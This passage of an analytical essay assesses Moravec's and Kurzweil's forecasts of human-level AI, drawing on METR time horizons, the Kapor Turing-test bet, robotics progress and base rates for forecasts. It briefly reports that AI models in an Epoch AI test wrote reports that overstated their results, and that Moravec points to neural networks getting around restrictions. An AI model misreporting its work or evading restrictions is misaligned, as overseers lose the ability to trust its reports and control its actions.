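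This is very fast progress on work that clients had paid for. But a freelance project has a written brief and ends on delivery, so the index leaves out much of what employees do, such as deciding which work is worth doing, keeping track of a project for months and dealing with colleagues. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that led its general index of ability.

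*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined METR's measure of task length, the 50% time horizon, as the time people typically take to complete the tasks at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes to do tasks that take people two hours. The horizon at 80% reliability is shorter, and the Mythos preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on that measure in May 2026.

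According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, METR's chart showed the horizon doubling every four months. At that rate, the 80% horizon would grow from about three hours in May 2026 to a working year of 2,000 hours in June 2029. Extending METR's trend can therefore produce Kurzweil's date without using his reasoning. But the calculation depends on a guess about how long a horizon would amount to human-level AI, just as Moravec's depended on a guess about how much computing a mind needs.

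The trend looks robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizon estimates were less certain, and a plausible systematic error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. With a doubling every four months, an error that size would shift a forecast by only about five months.

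Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent an equal gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking thirty. A small improvement could therefore enable a model to do tasks across that whole range and look like several doublings. Going from thirty minutes to five hours was much harder than going from three minutes to thirty, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line drawn through the early years may make later progress look easier than it is.

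METR's collection also has few long tasks. After METR (2026) enlarged it in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, so a horizon of a working year was far longer than anything it had measured. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

A computer could check the answers to most of METR's original tasks, and reinforcement learning improves models most at this kind of work. The new tasks include some that need judgment. METR asked models to design tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at test design, however. METR now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar"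 a year ago.

Results from inside AI companies point to a larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style time-horizon estimates with what OpenAI and Google had published about their employees' use of AI. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam's figure for the best models in September 2026 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which works out at about 12 minutes.

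The comparison behind those ratios is rough. Naam derived the longer horizons from a different index of ability rather than from METR's own tests. Naam also acknowledges that some of the tasks employees give AI may be impossible or badly explained. A human colleague would fail at some of those too. Even so, a horizon of hours on tidy tasks does not mean that people can rely on AI to finish hours of ordinary work.

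The measures provide the least evidence about original research, which would matter most for any sudden acceleration. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' written reports overstated these results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

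That was a single problem, and most human researchers would probably fail to invent a given method on demand. The test also doesn't measure how much AI can speed up research without having the central idea, such as by writing code and running experiments. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. But in its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, even though it had improved substantially on tasks with checkable answers.

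This evidence is compatible with human-level AI by 2029, but it does not make that date likely. AI is improving on paid projects and checkable tasks about as fast as we would expect if Kurzweil were right. The evidence is weakest for judgment and original work, where there are few measurements and no established trend to extend.

### Kurzweil's bet with Kapor

Kurzweil has also staked money on 2029. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet him that no computer would pass the Turing test by that year. Under the terms of *Bet 1* (2002), the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

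*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the full rules, which require much more than a short chat. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, spending two hours with each, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The computer and the people may invent life stories. Neither the judges nor the human contestants may use machine intelligence.

To pass a trial, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four contestants from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. If the judges could not tell it from the people, their rankings would be random, and the computer would finish in the top two about half the time, or somewhat more often because ties count in its favour. A perfect imitator could therefore fail a trial through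 bad luck. Each session has at least three trials, but the general rules don't set the number the computer must pass, so a committee that includes Kurzweil and Kapor or their representatives would have to decide.

No computer has won the bet for Kurzweil, though programs have passed easier tests. In 2014, the promoters of a chatbot called Eugene Goostman announced that it had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil was unimpressed.

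Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) reported a stronger result in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, then chose which was human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it 73% of the time, a clear pass under those rules. But a judge in the bet has two hours with each contestant, which leaves time to return to an earlier answer, set a long problem or watch for lapses in the persona.

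In September 2025, Metaculus users gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning his bet with Kapor, slightly below the 88% that Manifold quoted when it opened its Turing-test market. Kurzweil or any other committee member can call for an early session by raising the money to run it. Otherwise the deciding session takes place in 2029, and Kapor wins if no computer has passed the test by the end of that year.

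## Whether AI came by the route the forecasters described

Moravec and Kurzweil predicted how human-level AI would come about as well as when. Moravec expected it to grow out of robotics, and Kurzweil expected engineers to work out the brain's design and copy it. The leading AI systems of 2026 came by a different route, growing out of neural networks that learned to predict text. If human-level AI arrives close to one of their dates, the timing may have little to do with the reasons they gave.

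### Moravec's climb from lizard to human

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) compared three ways to build a mind. Researchers could imitate nervous systems directly, but he thought this would be very slow because examining a working brain is tedious. They could write reasoning programs, which already did some things well, but he estimated that these had solved only about a millionth of the problem. He expected the fastest progress from robotics, in which engineers would add abilities to machines a few at a time, in roughly the order that animals had evolved them.

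Moravec illustrated how his four generations of robots would differ by imagining a robot that bangs its elbow on a kitchen cabinet while making beef Stroganoff. The computing figures in the table come from his 1999 article.

| Generation | Computing power | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard-like | 5,000 MIPS | Follows its program and keeps banging its elbow until someone moves it or the manufacturer fixes the software |
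| Mouse-like | 100,000 MIPS | Learns from repeated knocks to use its other hand |
| Monkey-like | 5 million MIPS | Rehearses the recipe in a simulation and learns to avoid the cabinet before it starts cooking |
| Human-like | 100 million MIPS | Reasons in general terms about the world it has learned to simulate |

Moravec's account comes down to five claims that we can now check:

1. Machines master perception and movement first, and broad human-like reasoning comes last.
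2. By about 2010, robots the size of people can do almost any simple chore.
3. The reasoning comes from descendants of theorem provers and expert systems, which engineers add to robots that already understand their surroundings.
4. Robots learn most of what they know from examples. Large factory computers do the training, and manufacturers copy the results.
5. Machines overtake people at chess and theorem proving well before they do so at locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction.

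Moravec put reasoning last, although he is best known for observing that it is easy for computers. In *Mind Children* he wrote that it is "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance on intelligence tests", but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This contrast is now known as Moravec's paradox. By 1991, Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that could play chess as well as the world's top 100 players, but the best robots were unreliable at finding and moving the pieces.

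His explanation was that evolution had been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000. People are therefore extremely good at seeing and moving, which they do without thinking about it, and rather bad at logic.

The early reasoning programs, though, worked only from small amounts of tidy information people had prepared. Moravec gave the example of a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. He expected that model to come from robots' experience of the physical world, so he thought broad reasoning would have to wait for robots.

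Language models fit Moravec's paradox but contradict the order of his stages. They can write essays and computer programs while robots still struggle with housework, yet they learned about bicycles and diseases from text, without a body. Gwern published a list of interview questions for Moravec, including one suggested by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro about whether he had thought a body was necessary for human-level intelligence or just the practical way to get there. The 1991 essay recommends robotics as the fastest approach, which supports the second reading. If so, language models show that he misjudged which approach was fastest, but they don't show that he was wrong about what a mind requires.

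### Right about learning, wrong about neural networks

Moravec's claim about learning has held up best. In 1998, he observed that programmers had written robot software by hand when it filled a few hundred thousand bytes, but that programs of tens of millions of bytes learned most of their content from examples. He saw a parallel in biology, where an insect's genes can specify how its 100,000 or so neurons connect. Human genes hold only a few billion bits, far too few to do the same for 100 billion neurons, so much of the brain's structure has to come from learning.

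As he expected, language model developers also train a model centrally and then copy it, though they train it on far larger machines than the factory computers he had in mind.

His mouse-like generation of robots also anticipated reinforcement learning. Each possible action would have a numerical weight. When the robot hit something, a "pain" program would lower the weights of the actions it had just taken, and when a job went well, a "pleasure" program would raise them. He suggested that an owner could train the robot by saying "good" and "bad". Developers now do something similar when they use people's ratings of a chatbot's answers to train it.

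But Moravec dismissed neural networks, the kind of program that made learning so powerful. In his 1991 essay he listed them among the fads of the 1980s, along with expert systems and fuzzy logic, and said that each had produced simple demonstrations and then stalled on real problems. According to Huxiu, Geoffrey Hinton was developing modern neural networks on the same corridor as Moravec at Carnegie Mellon. ChatGPT's success surprised Moravec, who recalled in 2026 that the networks had seemed to him like a cargo cult, imitating the brain's structure without understanding it.

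Moravec had expected programmers to design separate modules for particular abilities and to decide every detail of a robot's motives. Neural networks develop their own internal structure during training, so their makers have no such control. He now doubts that people will be able to restrain these networks, and points to the ways the networks already get around restrictions. His early picture of obedient, well-understood machines depended on a method that developers did not use, so even a reader who trusts his dates has reason to be cautious about it.

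### Household and factory robots in 2026

Household robots are well behind Moravec's schedule. In 1999 he forecast that by 2010 robots as big as people, with lizard-like intelligence, would be vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage. In July 2026, about sixteen years after that date, Tau Robotics announced a pilot cleaning service in San Francisco whose humanoid robots vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the trash, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*.

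The pilot is open to 1,000 households at $30 an hour, and each robot costs $50,000 to make. A robot would have to clean for almost 1,700 paid hours, most of a full-time working year, to earn back its cost. Experts told CBS News that wider adoption would take years. Frandino (2026) explains in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* that earlier attempts to automate housework failed because of clutter and unpredictability.

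Moravec predicted a smaller machine more accurately. His 1999 article described a vacuum cleaner low enough to fit under furniture, which would learn its way around a home and return to a docking station to recharge and empty itself. He now owns a robot vacuum that he considers the first to do what he had hoped for in the 1980s.

Industry now uses far more robots, but most are not the general-purpose machines he had in mind. *Robots are questions as well as answers* (Mulgan, 2026) puts the number in industry at more than four million. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in a profile reproduced by his company Robust AI, points out that robots in wide use, such as an arm that repeats one action, are designed for specific jobs.

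Humanoid robots are still rare compared with industrial robots. Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. That is about 1% of the number of industrial robots already at work. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from theme parks, shops and other public venues, where a robot may be useful partly as an attraction. n-tv's *Humanoide Roboter* (2026) reported that carmakers and logistics companies were still testing humanoids in August.

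Slow computers cannot explain the delay. Moravec thought a lizard-like robot needed 5,000 MIPS. High-end desktop computers reached 1,000 MIPS in 1999, so even at the longest of his doubling times they would have passed 5,000 by 2004. The $2,000 computer of 2026 runs at roughly 20,000 times the speed he thought the robot needed, if one 16-bit operation counts as an instruction.

In the 1999 article, Moravec said his view that computing power was enough would be proved wrong if people eventually found human or animal skills that robots could not perform even with the power to match a whole brain. Robots have had cheap access to that much computing for only a year or two, so it is too early to say that any skill is permanently out of reach. But he thought simple chores needed only a tiny fraction of that power. Computing power did not determine how fast robotics, his own field, progressed.

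Better software may now be closing the gap. Gill Pratt, who designed a robotics competition for the US defence research agency DARPA in 2012, says that humanoid robots' brains have caught up and their moment has come (*IEEE Spectrum*, reposted as *The architect of the DARPA Robotics Challenge On Humanoids* (2026)). Roboticists used to collect data for one task at a time. The founders of Skild instead used large-scale data to build a foundation model, a general-purpose network of the kind behind chatbots (Fortune, 2026). *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* (Popa, 2026) describes a robot that packs orders and loads boxes using AI from another company, Physical Intelligence.

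Brooks is less optimistic and expects hype followed by disappointment. Fortune (2025) reported in December that many robots that could do backflips still had trouble climbing stairs or picking up a glass of water. Moravec had wanted his first generation of robots to manage stairs. If Pratt is right, robots will have become capable by adopting methods that first succeeded with text, nearly the reverse of the order Moravec predicted.

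### The landscape of human skills

In 1998, Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic and rote memorisation were in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the mountain peaks. He said the water had begun to cover the lowlands half a century earlier and had now reached the foothills, and he expected it to cover the peaks within another fifty years.

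Results in mathematics give the picture some support. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem dating from 1946. In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. The main result is proved in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). AI reached this level in mathematics before anyone could buy a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does, as we would expect from Moravec's landscape.

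However, AI did not become good at mathematics in the way Moravec expected. As evidence that computers had become powerful enough to prove theorems, he cited EQP, a program that in 1996 solved an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, or about 1.5 × 10^14 instructions. A computer as fast as Moravec's estimate for the brain could execute that many in a second and a half. If faster hardware had been all such programs needed, they should have transformed mathematics long before 2026. The models that did transform it had first learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

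AI learned to converse earlier than Moravec's landscape implied. He put social interaction on the highest ground and wrote that once the water covered the peaks, machines would "interact as intelligently as any human on any subject". ChatGPT could talk about almost any subject by the end of 2022, and GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test in 2025. Both came before AI's major results in mathematics.

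A defender could reply that exchanging text is only a small part of social interaction, since it leaves out faces, tone of voice and what people do together in person. Moravec's evolutionary argument supports this defence, because language is much younger than sight or movement and so should be easier for a machine. But Moravec did not place conversation by text in the foothills, as that argument implies he should have.

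The essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects more generally that nobody has ever tested the paradox. The paradox seems true because AI researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines, such as playing football, or hard for people but easy for machines, such as searching the web. They pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Leaving those out makes it look as if the harder a task is for people, the easier it is for machines.

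The essay also points out that computer vision was a standard example of a skill that was hard for AI, as the paradox predicts, until deep learning brought a breakthrough around 2012. This is good evidence against using the paradox to predict what AI will do next. The objection about the choice of tasks is weaker against Moravec's landscape, because he named particular skills and put them in order.

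The essay was too pessimistic in calling AI reasoning in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research "still very much unsolved", since the results in mathematics have gone a long way towards solving part of that problem. But it also suggested a reason mathematics might come first: AI improves quickly where it gets immediate and accurate feedback. A computer can check a proof, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and reliably.

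The availability of data and feedback explains the order in which AI gained abilities better than the evolutionary age of those abilities does. The internet held a huge supply of conversation, so chatbots came early. Computers can check proofs and run programs, so reinforcement learning then worked well in mathematics and coding. Robots had no comparable store of recorded movements to learn from, and a robot that practises in a real kitchen is slow and breaks things. This explanation benefits from hindsight, but unlike Moravec's, it accounts for the early success of conversation.

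### Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain

Kurzweil's route also makes claims that we can check:

1. Better scanners reveal in detail how the brain's regions work.
2. Engineers turn those discoveries into the software for human-level AI by 2029.
3. Most computing uses neural networks by about 2020.
4. In the 2030s, nanobots, robots small enough to travel through the brain's blood vessels, connect people's brains to computers in the cloud.

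The central claim, that brain scans would supply the software, has failed so far. Artificial neural networks borrowed their basic idea from biology decades before Kurzweil's forecast, but GPT-3 acquired its abilities by predicting text, not from a brain scan. According to Huxiu's account, Hinton did not know enough about the brain to model it correctly, but the networks worked anyway. Reasoning models then improved by practicing on problems with checkable answers, which did not require new neuroscience either.

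Kurzweil deserves more credit than Moravec for taking neural networks seriously. He was too early in expecting them to account for most computing by 2020, but companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips designed for neural-network calculations. He expected nanobots in the 2030s, so that prediction has not failed, but AI has come this far without them and its progress gives little reason to expect them by then.

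### Right timing by the wrong mechanism

Critics can now argue that even a correct date would be a coincidence. If Moravec expected robots to take until 2040 to reach human-level intelligence, and text-trained networks reached it around the same time, he would have been right about the year for the wrong reason. Gwern calls him vindicated, but one question GPT-5.5 Pro suggested for Moravec is about which part of his forecast was "accidentally right".

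A forecast that gets the route wrong also misleads people before its date arrives, because they use its stages to judge whether it is on schedule. Someone who believed Moravec's account in 2020 would have looked for robots with mouse-like minds, found that even the lizard-like ones were missing, and concluded that human-level AI was at least two or three decades away. GPT-3 appeared that year, so Moravec's stages would have made AI look behind schedule when it was not.

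Defenders reply that the argument from computing power never depended on the route. As a student, Moravec wrote that with enough power anything will fly. On this view, cheap computing makes many approaches possible at about the same time, and it doesn't matter which succeeds first. Moravec could be wrong about robots and still right about computing power, just as someone in 1890 could have been wrong about the shape of aeroplanes but right that light engines would make them possible.

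This argument defends the claim that computing matters well, but it makes any predicted date less precise. If several approaches become possible, the fastest will produce AI first, so a forecast based on a slower one should be too late. Robotics also shows that an approach can fall behind schedule even with enough computing. Text-trained networks succeeded when they did because developers had both the computing and a vast supply of text, and Moravec's argument covered only the computing.

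Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, offers a different defence, arguing that language models resemble brains far more than Yudkowsky and other critics of Moravec expected. He says their internal calculations correspond closely to those in the brain's language areas, and that the models show human-like biases and weaknesses, such as trouble with arithmetic and long-term planning. If trained networks do work somewhat as brains do, it was reasonable to estimate their computing needs from a brain, even if nobody copied one.

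The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks. A model trained on human writing could pick up human biases by imitating what people write, without working as a brain does. The point about weakness in arithmetic is also out of date, given what AI can now do in mathematics. Cannell also credits Moravec's side with predicting that AI would come from reverse-engineering the brain. Kurzweil held that view, but Moravec thought imitating nervous systems would be too slow.

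### Would the dates survive without the routes?

To test the claim that the forecasters got the date right by coincidence, we can remove the predicted route from each argument and check whether the date still follows from the rest.

Moravec's date for a fast, cheap computer still stands if his account of how AI would develop is set aside. He derived it from the price of computing, the retina and a budget of $1,000, none of which depends on robots advancing from lizard-level to human-level intelligence. But he based his estimate of the brain's speed on robot vision programs, which give little idea of how much computing a network trained on text will need. Without his account, there is less reason to think that AI requires a computer of that speed.

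Moravec's date of about 2040 for working AI is no longer justified. Going from a lizard-like 5,000 MIPS in 2010 to a human-like 100 million in 2040 takes 14.3 doublings in thirty years, or one every 25 months. That is slower than any doubling time he reported for computers since the war. At eighteen months per doubling, the hardware would have been ready in about 2031. He chose the later date because he thought each generation of robots would take about ten years. Without the robots, there is no reason to choose 2040 over 2030 or 2060.

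Kurzweil's case for human-level AI by 2029 also fails. He justified allowing ten years for software by the progress of brain scanning, and without the scans that figure is a guess. The hardware is late too. At 16-bit precision, the $2,000 computer of 2026 would need about 6.5 more doublings to reach his target. If performance keeps doubling every nineteen months, the average for consumer machines since 1999, the hardware would arrive in about 2036 and, after his ten years for software, the AI in about 2046.

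Kurzweil could reply that his forecast doesn't depend on a particular route, because someone will always find the software within a decade or so of getting the hardware. His 2024 book comes close to making this argument when it attributes language models to the falling price of computing. But this is not the argument he originally gave for his date, and he would still have to explain why AI advanced so much before his hardware target became affordable.

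Whether Kurzweil's prediction for 2045 could come true by another route depends on how he defines the Singularity. His 2005 definition only compares the capacity of the computers made in a year with that of all human brains, so it doesn't matter how AI is achieved. In 2024 he defined the Singularity as the connection of brains to the cloud, which is itself part of the route he described.

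## How much a correct date would prove

If human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will have named the year three decades in advance. That would prove less than it seems to, because since the 1950s many people have predicted when human-level AI would arrive, and one of them was likely to come close.

### Other people's dates

I. J. Good, a British statistician, wrote in 1965 that people would probably build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century. He relied on his own judgement rather than a trend in computer prices. In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, based mainly on hardware progress. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Bostrom's 1997 paper made the case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of the twenty-first century, using estimates of the brain's computing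 power and the progress of neuroscience.

Throughout the 2000s, Shane Legg predicted that roughly human-level AI would arrive in 2025. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he turned this prediction into a probability distribution. His most likely year was still 2025, but the average was 2028, and he was 90% confident that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036. He extended the trend in supercomputer speed to 2030, but thought that finding the right algorithms had become the main problem.

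| Forecast | Date | Did it rest on hardware? | Result if human-level AI arrives in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | by 2000 | No | At least 29 years too early |
| Moravec, 1976 | about 1986 | Yes | 43 years too early |
| Vinge, 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Mainly | Inside the range |
| Bostrom, 1997 | by about 2033 | Yes, with neuroscience | Inside the range |
| Moravec, 1990s | about 2040 | Partly | 11 years too late |
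| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2029 | Yes, plus about ten years for software | Exact |
| Legg, 2009 | 2028 | Partly | One year too early |
| Cotra, 2020 | about 2052 | Yes | 23 years too late |

Vinge and Bostrom were forecasting something more intelligent than people, so 2029 would vindicate them only if superhuman AI followed quickly.

Legg's date does not independently support Kurzweil's. Legg said in a 2023 interview with Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he formed his view around 2001 after reading Kurzweil's 1999 book. He took from it that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades, which would reward anyone who found algorithms able to use them. He expected that in the 2020s developers could start training models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime.

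This is much closer to what happened than Moravec's robots or Kurzweil's brain scans. But Legg was describing his reasoning more than twenty years later, when he already knew about language models. In his 2009 post, he wrote more about neuroscience, although he expected machine-learning methods, including early deep networks, to take over the role of the brain's cortex within about ten years.

Carl Shulman asked in a comment on the 2009 post how Legg could be 90% confident when other well-informed people disagreed. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AI gave similar dates, but conceded that this was probably a biased sample. He still names 2028, but for a more modest achievement. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he now gives even odds on a system that can do the cognitive tasks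 most people can do, with the full range of human thought following three to six years later.

### Always about twenty years away

Critics of AI forecasts often say that human-level AI is always twenty years off. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this on 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong converted each of those 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

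Of the 95 predicted dates, 34 fell between 16 and 25 years after the forecast. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Forecasters often disagreed by 50 years or more. Only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which is evidence against another popular theory, that people expect AI just in time to save them from death.

The paper also mistakenly reported that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the two researchers had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. As a result, Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

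Armstrong then sorted the forecasts by profession, and AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reports the result. The groups are small, but their forecasts differ. Among people working specifically on general AI, 54% of the dates fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else.

The cluster around twenty years remains after the correction. A cynical explanation is that a date twenty years off makes a forecaster's work sound important without much risk of embarrassment during their career. The cluster could also come from who chooses to publish, since someone who thinks AI is a century away has little reason to announce a date. Donald Michie's survey in the 1970s fits this second explanation. Most of the computer scientists he asked thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014,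 yet the database appears to count the whole survey as one prediction.

Armstrong and Sotala had a separate objection to hardware forecasts. People can often predict how long a job will take if it needs only money and steady work, but not when someone will have a new idea. An argument from Moore's law therefore has to show that AI needs no new ideas, and they found that forecasters often skipped this step. McCarthy had made a similar complaint to Moravec in 1976.

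### What luck alone would produce

Suppose 20 forecasters know nothing and spread their dates evenly over a century, one every five years. Whenever AI arrives, about two of them will be within five years of the right date. If they pick their years at random instead, the chance that at least one comes that close is 88%.

Real forecasters' dates cluster. If 20 people with the habits of Armstrong and Sotala's sample had made forecasts in 2008, about seven would have chosen a year from 2024 to 2033. A date near 2029 was therefore an ordinary forecast when Legg published his in 2009. Kurzweil looked thirty years ahead, beyond the usual cluster, so his date would be more impressive if it proved correct.

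Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much more. Let p be the probability, before the result is known, that a forecaster's method tracks something real. Let R be the chance of a hit if it does, and L the chance of a hit by luck. After a hit, the probability that the method is sound becomes:

p × R ÷ (p × R + (1 − p) × L)

Suppose p, the probability that the method is sound before the date is checked, is 20%. Suppose also that a sound method comes within five years of the right date half the time, and a random guess does so 10% of the time. One hit then raises the probability that the method is sound from 20% to 56%. Getting the exact year right adds little. If a sound method's errors follow a bell curve, an exact hit is about 5.4 times as likely with a sound method as with a random guess, compared with 5 times for a hit within five years.

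That calculation assumes we chose the forecaster before knowing the result. If we wait until AI arrives and then credit whoever was closest, we learn only that at least one person got the date right. The next table shows how much evidence that provides, assuming a 20% chance that one person in the group has a sound method and that everyone else is guessing.

| Number of forecasters | Chance of at least one hit if all are guessing | Chance if one has a sound method | Probability of a sound method after a hit |
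|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 56% |
| 5 | 41% | 67% | 29% |
| 20 | 88% | 93% | 21% |

With 20 forecasters, a correct date is almost worthless as evidence. Kurzweil's date is stronger evidence than that, because he was well known for predicting 2029 long before language models existed, and his bet with Kapor had fixed the year in public by 2002. But few of the people now impressed by the date had singled him out in 1999, so for most of them the strength of the evidence lies somewhere between the first row and the last.

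The method's misses should count too. On the same assumptions, a miss is 0.56 times as likely from a sound method as from a guess (0.5 ÷ 0.9). If AI arrives in 2029, both of Moravec's forecast dates, 1986 and 2040, will have missed by more than five years. Adding those misses to Kurzweil's hit lowers the probability that the method is sound from 56% to 28%. Adding Cotra's miss lowers it to 18%, slightly below where it started. Counting Legg as another hit would raise it to 52%, but he got the idea from Kurzweil, so his forecast isn't independent evidence.

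These percentages are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. One could object that Moravec's student essay was a rough first attempt, or that missing by 11 years over four decades is respectable. Widening the margin to fifteen years would make his 2040 forecast a hit, but it would also make lucky hits three times as common. The arithmetic does show that a verdict on hardware extrapolation depends heavily on which forecasts are counted, and a reader who has heard only of the 2029 forecast has left out most of them.

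### Kurzweil's other predictions

Kurzweil has made hundreds of dated predictions, which give a better idea of his reliability than one date can. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 predictions he had made in the 1990s about 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", or 86% in total. He called 17 partly correct and three wrong.

For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong divided the same book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them. A separate group graded them through Youtopia, a site where people earned points for volunteering. In 2020, Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019.

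| Who graded | Predictions for | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

Much of the disagreement over Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 comes from how generously the grader reads them. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct because people carried devices in their pockets and wore iPods pinned to their blouses. He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and in grading this he counted cameras and music players as portable computers. He thought his prediction of displays that project images onto the eye was met because some existed.

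He was also flexible about timing. In 2010 he counted predictions as essentially correct if they were a few years from coming true, arguing that he had dated them by decade. He later told Fortune (2017) that 78% had been correct "exactly to the year". Those were the same 115 predictions, and he could not have been right to the year about them when he had dated them only by decade.

The number of predictions depends on who divides up the text. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* discusses an earlier count in which Kurzweil gave himself 102 out of 108. Splitting a sentence into separate predictions can raise or lower his score. He predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which gave him half credit for the sentence.

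Kurzweil fairly complained that one critic had listed three of his correct predictions and five false ones and ignored more than a hundred others. The volunteers graded every prediction, but they may have been less charitable than he deserved, or unaware of products that already existed. Such errors could explain part of the gap between 42% and 86%, but probably not all of it, since even the friendlier group called nearly half the statements false.

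Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very bad at grading himself. He thought even a score of 30% was far better than chance, because many of the predictions were specific. But nobody has worked out what score an informed person would have got in 1999, and the predictions vary greatly in difficulty. The prediction for 2019 that volunteers rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue. The five they unanimously called false all concerned virtual reality or contact at a distance.

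For the 2029 date, the direction of Kurzweil's errors matters more than how often he was wrong. He usually expected things too soon. Some readers of the assessments have suggested that his predictions come true about ten years late, or take twice as long as he allowed. For a forecast made in 1999 for 2029, the first correction gives 2039 and the second 2059. His record would therefore have given little reason to expect the 2029 forecast to succeed, even if it did.

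A commenter who went back to *Assessing Kurzweil* after 2019 noticed that Kurzweil had done better on software, such as speech recognition and machine translation, than on hardware and biology. This counts in his favour, because human-level AI is a prediction about software. But it is odd support for hardware extrapolation if the method's best-known user was least reliable about hardware.

### The sceptics by the same rules

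In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves replied to Kurzweil in an article, *The Singularity Isn't Near*. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. They said its software would require understanding the brain in detail, duplicating one, or creating something equivalent from scratch, and they thought science was moving too slowly for the first of these.

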